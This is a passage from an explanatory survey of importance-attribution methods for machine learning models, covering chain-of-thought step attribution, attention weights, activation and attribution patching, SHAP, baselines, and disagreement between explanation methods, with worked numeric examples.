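Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues score how much each step depends on the question and on earlier steps. They delete one unit of text at a time, record the average log-probability per token of every later step, and fit a linear formula. One run per unit is enough to score all pairs of a unit and a later step.

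On grade-school maths problems, deleting the units this method ranked highest reduced the log-probability of later steps by 3 to 19 percent more than deleting those ranked highest by the better version of an earlier method, Thought Anchors. Asking a language model to rank the steps did much worse. Wei and colleagues also found that the models relied heavily on the question at the start of their reasoning, then less, then more again in the middle or later part. They suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer they have reached.

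In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a language model's reasoning after each sentence, make the model answer immediately, and record its confidence. A sentence's importance is how much the model's confidence increases when that sentence is added. In most cases a single sentence caused most of the increase, often well before the end of the reasoning. Gemma 4 26B typically settled on its answer after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

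This calculation credits sentences only in the order the model wrote them, so a sentence that repeats an earlier result gets almost no credit, even if it would have been enough by itself. A checking step with a low value might still have caught a mistake if there had been one. Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in the text that gpt-oss-20b wrote after it had settled on an answer. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers, 95 percent of the answers stayed the same, but when they changed half, only 72 percent did, so the later text can still matter if it contains errors.

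Saturation can also result from choosing an output that leaves almost nothing to explain. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) scored parts of four small models by how much removing them reduced the log-probability of the final answer. A chain of thought usually states the answer before the model gives it formally, so the model only has to copy the answer and is almost certain of every token in it.

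Mishra then used the values to decide which parts of the models to remove to make them smaller. In the two models with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the parts that scored lowest for the final answer reduced accuracy on maths problems by 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points more than removing those that scored lowest for the reasoning tokens. Results for the two larger models were too variable to show whether the same was true. Saturation may not be the main cause of the difference, because scoring the final answer without giving the model the chain of thought, which left it far less certain, led to equally poor choices.

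Importance values can also help shorten a model's reasoning. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) keeps only the highest-scoring tokens of each reasoning chain and trains the model on the shortened chains.

### Attention weights as importance

Current language models use attention to mix information between tokens, as vision transformers do between image patches. They have many *attention heads*, and each head computes its own weights for the current token and those before it. These weights are positive, add up to 1 and are already computed in every run, so they look like ready-made importance values.

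In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on an older type of model, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and then combines the words using a single set of attention weights. They reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably agree with other importance measures, and that changing the weights did not reliably change the prediction. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.37, and the correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. Correlations with gradients were much higher, about 0.65, in simpler models that process each word separately. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information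 between words before it applies attention, so the weight at a word's position also covers information from its neighbours. In one negative review, the model's attention was mostly on "waste", but other weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the correlation results but disputed the argument from alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the real weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had constructed a separate set of alternatives for each text without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation without being the only possible one.

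Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention mattered in their models by giving every word equal weight. Accuracy hardly changed on two news datasets, so attention was of little use there and those datasets could not be used to test whether it explains predictions. They then trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. When they used the weights to guide a simpler model that saw each word without its context, the original weights usually worked much better. For film reviews, the model scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one medical dataset, however, both worked equally well.

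In 2022, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* reported that the same training did not produce alternative weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This weakens the argument from alternative weights for these tasks, but the low correlations are harder to dismiss. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a similar 2019 finding by Serrano and Smith that deleting words with high attention often had little effect, while deleting words with low attention sometimes had a large effect.

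The early experiments mostly concerned classifiers, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out, but attention can also mislead in models that generate text. An attention weight measures how much a head takes from a position, but not how the model uses that information. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word. The average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it obeyed, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

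Later methods combine attention with other information. *Contribution Weights* (2026) also takes into account the size and direction of what each token adds to a head's output, and predicts the effect of deleting tokens better than raw attention does. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how much weight to give each head. They run the model on 32 versions of each of 2,000 example texts, with random parts deleted from each version, and choose one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicts the effects of the deletions. These roughly 64,000 runs are needed only once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the results are about as accurate as those from methods that make many deletions for every answer. Averaging the heads worked poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models they tested.

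### Scoring units inside the model

Researchers also assign importance values to a model's internal parts, such as neurons and attention heads. The standard experiment is *activation patching*, which compares two similar prompts. For example, the prompts might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and the output might be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, replaces one head's activation with its activation from the Colosseum prompt, and records the change in the output as that head's importance value. Activation patching is therefore a form of occlusion that uses the other prompt as the baseline.

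Activation patching takes a separate run for every part. One of Mishra's smallest models has about 250,000 neurons of the relevant kind, so testing them all would take 250,000 runs per prompt. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

estimated effect = gradient at a × (a′ − a)

where a is the current activation and a′ is its replacement. This is gradient times input with a different baseline, and it is inaccurate when the output doesn't change in a straight line. Suppose the output is a², and a changes from 1 to 3. The output rises by 8, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

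*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a second-order term equal to half the curvature times the squared change. In the example, this is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 8. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond, so the shape of a neuron's own function doesn't predict the error well. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that makes the change in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent.

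Other corrections target specific causes of error or specific parts of the model. *AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons attribution patching misses important parts: attention weights can be saturated, and large positive and negative effects can cancel out. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four parts of the small model GPT-2 accounted for 80 percent of the error in one test, so measuring a few parts exactly can correct much of the error.

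Better estimates don't help if the effects are too small to measure. In one model, Mishra found that rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons. The sum of the single-neuron effects usually had the opposite sign from the effect of removing the whole group.

#### SHAP on sparse autoencoder features

Single neurons can also be hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of units from a large set, with only a few active at a time. Many of these units correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers call the units features, although they are not parts of the input.

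In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP can identify the autoencoder features that affect a language model. They used film review sentences, GPT-2 Small, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the model's seventh layer. They trained two small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from the active features whether a sentence is positive or negative. One was linear and the other was a neural network. They computed SHAP values for the probes' predictions and averaged them over 2,000 sentences.

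They then strengthened each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table gives rank correlations with these changes. "Importance" compares sizes only, while "direction" also includes the signs.

| Values compared with the intervention | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
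| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

Both importance correlations for SHAP were statistically significant but weak, and neither of its directional correlations was distinguishable from zero. Integrated Gradients gave similar results. In the neural network probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods did not guarantee that they matched the interventions.

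The result supports only limited conclusions about SHAP, because the SHAP values explain a probe, while the interventions test GPT-2 itself. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive sentence even if GPT-2 does not use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". For the linear probe, the SHAP values were exact, so errors in computing them can't explain the mismatch.

Averaging probably also contributed to the poor directional result. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average activations in the 2,000 sentences and in the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets came from the same collection, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly due to chance. The probe's weights, which don't have this problem, had a directional correlation of 0.410. SHAP values for single sentences also did better on direction than the averages,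 although their correlations with the effects of removing features were only 0.09 to 0.14. The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task.

#### Attribution graphs

A list of importance values leaves out the steps between input and output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) try to recover these steps by scoring the connections between internal units. They replace some of the model's layers with a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what those layers compute. An *attribution graph* then shows how the input tokens affect the transcoder's features, and how those features affect one another and the next token.

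The value of a connection between two features is the activation of the sending feature times the weight of the connection. If the sending feature has activation 2 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the receiving feature. The contributions add up to the receiving feature's total input, so a form of completeness holds at every step. They add up this way because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt.

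Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". In their graph of the model's computation, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for the letters D, A and G, which then raise the score of "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

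The graph also describes a substitute for the model. For an 18-layer model, the substitute built with the largest transcoder gave the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each graph, the researchers add the remaining errors back in so that the outputs match exactly, but the substitute could still reach them in a different way. They therefore changed features in the original model to check the graphs, and the effects mostly matched. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for other models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts replications by researchers from organisations including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

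The extra detail makes the graphs more complex. Removing the least influential parts of a graph typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth but loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Even then, a graph for one token often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

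## Why do different methods give the same feature different values?

For the small model f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), occlusion gives the two features values of 6 and 4, LIME gives them 5 and 3, and Integrated Gradients gives them 4 and 2. All three calculations are correct. Occlusion measures how far the output falls when one feature is removed, LIME measures how much a feature adds on average across altered copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients divides the change in output from a baseline among the features. A single method can also give different values for the same prediction, because the user has to choose a baseline and decide what it means for a feature to be absent, and because the method often relies on random samples.

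### Changing the baseline

With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ twice as much credit as x₂. Other baselines give very different results:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Change to explain | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The ranking reverses between the first row and the second. A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline can't account for any of the change between them, so it gets zero however much the model depends on it. Shapley values for these three baselines match those in the table. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar example and conclude that each answer is valid for its own comparison.

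A black baseline gives black pixels no credit because they are the same in the baseline and in the photograph. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes the danger for X-rays, where black pixels can indicate a fracture. With the usual black baseline, the map will mark the fracture as unimportant even if the network relied on it.

A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels. Sarpong and Commey prefer a blurred copy or an average image, but with a blurred copy, areas of even colour get little credit because blurring barely changes them.

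The baseline can also change a value's sign. In the lender's formula, each year in the job adds 2 points. An applicant with two years gets +4 for job tenure when compared with someone who has none, and −2 when compared with the average of three years. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues showing that switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign for most of an input's features.

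Some methods average the values over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data, instead of relying on one. A black pixel then gets credit from every baseline in which it isn't black. But the average can hide how much the values differ between baselines. Averaging the first two rows of the table gives 2 and 3, which match neither row.

Being able to choose the baseline can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest that an explanation of a loan refusal could use a baseline that matches the applicant in everything they can't change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to things they can change. If the applicant with five years in the job and four missed payments can't change their job tenure, the baseline could be someone with five years and one missed payment. Job tenure then gets 0 instead of +4, and missed payments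 still get −9.

#### The same baseline, different routes

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The output rises from 0 to 216. Integrated Gradients assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

The Shapley value of x₂ is 46, the average of the 1 it adds if it comes first and the 216 − 125 = 91 it adds if it comes second. Integrated Gradients raises both features together in the ratio 5 to 1. Because their gradients are always equal, it divides the total between them in the same ratio.

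Each method is the only one that satisfies a certain list of axioms. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, the lists differ in one item:

- Integrated Gradients satisfies *proportionality*. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the importance values are proportional to the features' own values.
- Shapley values with a single baseline satisfy *demand monotonicity*. If raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must never lower its importance value.

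A proof of uniqueness therefore can't settle which method to use, because a user must first decide which of these two properties matters more. The two methods also run the model on different inputs. For a photograph and a black baseline, Integrated Gradients uses darker versions of the whole photograph, while a Shapley calculation uses versions with some pixels blacked out, which look less like real photographs.

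### Two meanings of "absent"

SHAP usually replaces an absent feature with values from a dataset and averages the model's outputs. Two ways of choosing these values give the same result if the features are statistically independent, but can give very different results if they are related.

Suppose a model is f = x₁, so it never uses x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both average 0. In the input being explained, both are 1. One option is to replace absent features with values from any row of the data, independently of the known features. Another is to condition on the known features, using only rows that share their values.

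| Known features | Average output, independent replacement | Average output, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

The options differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. Independent replacement draws x₁ from all rows, where it averages 0. Conditioning uses only the rows where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in those rows.

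Readers can't tell from the name "SHAP" which option the software used. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning, but that KernelSHAP approximates this by replacing absent features independently. TreeSHAP has a version for each option.

#### Should an unused feature get credit?

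Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example to argue that conditioning is wrong. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, an experimenter would set it to a value and leave the others as they would have been anyway, which is what independent replacement does.

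Conditioning mixes up the effects of different inputs. Someone who learns that x₂ is 1 also learns that x₁ is 1, and the output rises because of x₁. Janzing and colleagues therefore think the approximation in KernelSHAP is right and the definition it approximates is wrong. They warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

The result seems to violate the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that adds nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the game, not to the model. Under conditioning, adding x₂ to the empty coalition raises the average output from 0 to 1, so it is not a dummy in that game. The Shapley values are correct for the game, but the game doesn't describe which inputs the model uses.

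Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a real dataset of 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model to predict how far the disease would progress within a year, and the model used only three of the ten features. Conditioning gave non-zero values to the other seven. This could mislead an auditor checking whether a model ignores a forbidden feature, because a non-zero value would suggest that the model uses it.

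Rare values also cause a problem. If no other patient shares any of the exact measurements in a record, any one measurement is enough to identify that patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so after averaging over all orders, every feature has the same value. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Treating nearby measurements as equal helps, but the feature values then depend on how close measurements must be to count as equal.

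Kumar and colleagues describe the opposing position of Adler and colleagues (2018), who ask what information a feature carries. In redlining, lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, which excluded Black applicants. A model could have the same effect by using addresses, even if it never received anyone's race. Independent replacement would always give race a value of zero, but conditioning could give it a large value, which an auditor looking for such substitutes would want to see.

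The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from an explanation. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, independent replacement measures functional importance, while conditioning measures statistical importance as well. Janzing and colleagues have the better case if the explanation should describe the model. Conditioning gives ½ and ½ whether the model is x₁, x₂ or the average of the two, so it can't show which column the model uses.

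However, independent replacement has a serious drawback, because it creates off-distribution inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two. If the first two contain 2 and 3, the third must contain 6, but independent replacement might put 10 there. Such a row would not appear in the training data, but the model's output for it still affects the importance values. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can exploit this to build a discriminatory model whose explanations look fair.

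Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditioning avoids impossible rows, but it requires a second model of how the features relate, with a different distribution for every coalition. Errors in that second model affect the explanation.

### Adding a copy of a column

Under conditioning, the values also depend on which columns the user includes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and both average 0. For f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ at (1, 1), conditioning gives Shapley values of 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Adding a third column, x₃, that is an exact copy of x₂ changes neither the formula nor the output for any row.

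| Columns in the explanation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 4 | 2 | – |
| x₁, x₂ and the copy x₃ | 4.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Together, x₂ and its copy get only 1.33, not the 1 each that one might expect. The interaction is worth 4 points, which go to whichever feature completes the pair. x₁ completes it more often when x₂ has a copy, because x₁ is then more likely to come after at least one of the two identical columns.

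Kumar and colleagues, who derived the general formula, note that this could affect fairness audits. If x₂ is a protected characteristic and x₃ is a seemingly neutral column that always matches it, two audits of the same model could report different influence for x₂, depending on whether the auditor counted x₃ as a feature.

Frye and colleagues propose using causal knowledge to break the tie. If x₂ causes x₃, the calculation can include only orders in which x₂ comes before x₃, so the copy, x₃, gets a value of zero. This requires someone to know which column causes which. Kumar and colleagues consider such heavy dependence on causal knowledge a significant limitation.

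Independent replacement gives x₃ a value of 0 and leaves the other values at 4 and 2, because the formula doesn't use the copy. But if training had produced 2x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃, which has the same output for every real row, x₂ and x₃ would get 1 each.

### Shares of the output and logical rules

Shapley values can also conflict with a stricter definition of relevance from logic. Under this definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a set of features whose current values guarantee the output, where dropping any one feature from the set would remove that guarantee.

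When x₁ is true and x₂ is false, x₁ alone guarantees that the expression "x₁ OR x₂" is true, so x₂ is irrelevant. As in the "1 OR 1" example, the expression is true with probability 3/4 before either value is known. Learning that x₂ is false lowers this to 1/2 if x₁ is still unknown, and changes nothing if x₁ is already known. The Shapley value of x₂ is therefore −1/8, and that of x₁ is 3/8.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can conflict with logical relevance, giving zero to a relevant feature or a non-zero value to an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions in which an irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one. Both papers conclude that Shapley values can mislead decision-makers.

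The conclusion holds for anyone who reads a high value as "this feature was needed for the result". It is a less convincing argument against Shapley values in general, because −1/8 correctly measures a different quantity, the average change in the expected output from learning x₂.

### Repeated runs and retrained models

Many methods use random samples, so two people can get different values even when they choose the same method, baseline and definition of an absent feature. Boggust and colleagues report that separate runs of LIME or SHAP on the same prediction can give significantly different results.

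In the small model, this can change the ranking. In one of the two orders x₂ gets more credit than x₁, so a single random order puts the wrong feature first half the time. With ten random orders, x₂ still comes out ahead about 5 percent of the time, and with 100 it practically never does. More samples reduce this kind of disagreement, but not disagreement caused by different baselines. Fixing the random seed makes the numbers repeatable but no more accurate.

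How much the variation matters depends on what the explanation is used for. A radiologist told Boggust and colleagues that slightly different highlights could affect a diagnosis, because it can depend on a small area of the image. A model developer was more positive, because a network may have several sets of pixels that are each enough for a confident answer, and the developer hoped varied maps would reveal more of them.

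Retraining the model can also change the values. With the copied column from above, 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ and 2x₁ + 4x₁x₃ make identical predictions for every real row, so no accuracy test on real data can distinguish them. Independent replacement gives the first model values of 4, 2 and 0, and the second 4, 0 and 2. Both explanations are accurate, but someone who had only one of the models might conclude that the column with a value of 0 doesn't matter for prediction. Conditioning gives the same values for both models because it only uses rows that could occur.

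Many columns in real data are closely related, though rarely exact copies, such as age, job tenure and account balance in credit data. Training often starts from random parameters, so two runs can produce models that rely on different columns but are almost equally accurate. A high value shows that one particular model relies on a column, but other good models may not. Retraining the model a few times and comparing the explanations would show how much the values depend on chance. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is an open problem how to express this uncertainty in an explanation, and whether to give each feature a range of values instead of one number.

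### How much do methods disagree in practice?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first interviewed 25 data scientists from three US companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

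Nearly all of them, 24 of 25, thought that the numbers from different methods could not be compared directly. They did expect the methods to agree on which features matter most, in what order, and in which direction. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures of agreement. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision and list these top three features:

| Rank | First explanation | Second explanation |
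|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (−) | Missed payments (−) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Debt (−) |
| 3 | Debt (−) | Income (−) |

If these are the only features in the model, the six measures give the following results:

| Measure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share also in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
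| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |

They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used four datasets. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, along with a commercial program's rating of how likely each is to reoffend. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The other two were a collection of news sentences sorted by topic and a large set of photographs. The researchers trained four kinds of model on COMPAS and German Credit, from logistic regression to a neural network.

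For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least several defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Two pairs agreed well across models and measures: the plain gradient with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed more.

We would expect this pattern from what the methods measure. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both measure rates of change, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both estimate contributions in the unit of the output. Much of the disagreement among these four methods therefore comes from comparing rates of change with contributions.

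Disagreement was stronger for text. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words, which make up about a quarter of an average sentence. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Because the two pairs differed in method as well as in the units they scored, these results don't show how much of the gap came from the units alone.

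Some of the measures are hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and two random lists share 71 percent on average, so high feature agreement means little there. Rank agreement, by contrast, can overstate disagreement. If one method adds a new feature at the top and leaves the rest in order, every other feature moves down one place and rank agreement is zero. A version that gives partial credit for nearby ranks showed somewhat less disagreement.

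#### How people chose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies. Twelve of them had also taken part in the interviews. In 68 percent of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

That figure can't be used to estimate how often people would see disagreement in their work. According to the main text, the researchers selected examples with high disagreement, but according to the appendix, they selected those with the highest rank correlation, which would mean high agreement.

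The participants' choices are more informative. When KernelSHAP was one of two conflicting explanations, they relied on it 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 7.0 percent for gradient times input. They gave three main kinds of reason:

- 33 percent of the reasons concerned the method itself, such as better theory or a more recent paper.
- 32 percent were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better.
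- 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP are better for tables.

None of these reasons shows which explanation better describes the model for a given prediction. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is the most worrying, because people often want an explanation to find out whether the model is doing something they didn't expect.

Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful, but different measures of faithfulness often rank the methods differently.

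### Proposals for dealing with disagreement

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey argue that methods computing different quantities should not be expected to agree. They consider a disagreement informative about the model only if both methods use the same baseline, path, definition of an absent feature and way of altering the input. Before a disagreement is reported, they recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same features, then comparing baselines and definitions of absence, and then measuring the sampling error. They count only a difference that remains after these checks as a real disagreement.

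This explains why the gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked features differently on COMPAS, and it would stop people from treating every such difference as a fault. But the condition is so strict that few pairs of methods meet it, and it doesn't help someone who has to make a decision from two conflicting charts. A loan applicant who asks "why was I refused?" hasn't specified a baseline, and each method answers a more precise question than that.

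Sarpong and Commey also propose a checklist of ten things that any study using importance values should report:

- About the question: the model and the output to explain, what counts as a feature and how the display alters the values, and the baseline.
- About the method: the meaning of absence, the path or sampling plan, the axioms that hold, and the number of samples with the random seeds and the likely error.
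- About the evidence: whether the explanation changes when someone randomises the model's parameters, a measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and any known weaknesses that apply.

With this information, another researcher could repeat the calculation and see why a second study got different values. But the checklist doesn't rule out any choice, so two studies could report all ten items and still give the applicant different reasons, and the reader wouldn't know which to use. The checklist is a proposal and isn't presented as an accepted standard.

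Boggust and colleagues' saliency cards each document a method rather than a particular result. Each card covers ten properties, including whether repeated runs match, how much the results depend on the user's settings, what access to the model the method needs, how long it takes, and how easily people can understand the values. The researchers drew these properties from 33 evaluations and 25 papers that introduced methods.

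They tested the cards in interviews with nine people, including radiologists, computational biologists and developers of saliency methods. The participants had mostly chosen methods because they were popular or familiar, but with the cards they started from what their task required. A computational biologist who could only use a model through a website needed a method that works without access to the model's parameters. A radiologist wanted a method with few settings, because a vendor might set them wrongly for medical images.

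The cards help people choose a method before seeing its output, which removes the temptation to pick whichever chart looks right. They help less with choices within a method. A card for Integrated Gradients can include a warning that the baseline matters, but someone who understands the images still has to choose the baseline. Nine interviews also can't show whether using the cards leads to more accurate explanations.

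According to Krishna and colleagues' summary, Han and colleagues (2022) found that all the methods they studied approximate the model with a linear formula, but over different neighbourhoods of the input and with different definitions of error. Han and colleagues therefore propose that users decide which neighbourhood matters and pick the method whose formula fits the model best there.

In the LIME example, the best weights for the small model are 6 and 4 when the formula is fitted close to the input, but 4 and 2 when every combination of present and absent features counts equally. A lender who wants to know the effect of a slightly higher income needs a formula that fits close to the input, while someone who wants to know what the model does when whole features are missing needs one that fits all the combinations.

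This is the only one of these proposals that can identify a best method, and a user can check the fit by running the model. But the user still has to choose the neighbourhood, which is as hard as choosing a baseline, and the neighbourhood may include off-distribution inputs. If the model is strongly nonlinear within it, even the best linear formula will fit badly. The rule is also suitable only if the purpose of an explanation is to approximate the model. Someone who wants a fair division of the output, or wants to know whether a forbidden feature carries information, would need a different test.

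## What changes when the values are scaled, coloured, ranked or averaged?

Two explanations can start from the same importance values and give readers different impressions. Before anyone sees the values, software usually scales them, turns them into colours, merges some of them or drops all but the largest. In the loan example, job tenure contributed +4 to the applicant's score and missed payments contributed −9. A bar chart with signs shows that tenure helped. A list that names only the two features with the largest absolute values also includes tenure, and the applicant could easily mistake it for a reason for the refusal.

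### From pixel values to colours

Many methods return three signed numbers for each pixel of a photograph, one each for red, green and blue, but a map has room for only one colour per pixel. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, considered four ways to merge the three numbers for networks that detect disease and damage in grain. Three invented pixels show how the results differ:

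| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Mean | Maximum | Largest absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3, 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −2, −2, −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean shows no net effect for pixel A, but the other three rules give it the highest value. The last two rules also hide that pixel C lowered the score. Adding each pixel's three numbers gives 0, 3 and −6, and preserves completeness if the original values had it. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) uses a recipe from SmoothGrad that adds the absolute values, which would give 6, 3 and 6.

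#### Dropping the sign

Smilkov and colleagues found that taking the absolute values of gradients gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs. They suggest this is because the sign of a gradient depends on the background. If a network recognises a ball, making the ball brighter may raise the score against a dark background and lower it against a bright one, although the ball is the evidence in both cases. The digits in a standard collection of handwritten digits are always white, so a positive gradient there indicates evidence for the label.

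This is a good reason to drop the sign from a gradient map of a photograph, but a weaker reason to drop it from a map of contributions, where the sign shows whether a pixel counted for or against the label. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, warn that without signs, maps from two very different networks can look alike. They also found that negative values often lie beside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges, and in those cases the negative values only add clutter. In other images, a whole object counts against the label. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative values only if they are mostly redundant.

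The best way to process importance values depends on the kind of data. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compared ways of processing them for recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Absolute values worked best for the standard 12-lead recording. But when the researchers transferred the values from that recording to a 3D reconstruction, using absolute values lowered one measure of agreement, a rank correlation, to −0.07.

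#### Clipping the extremes

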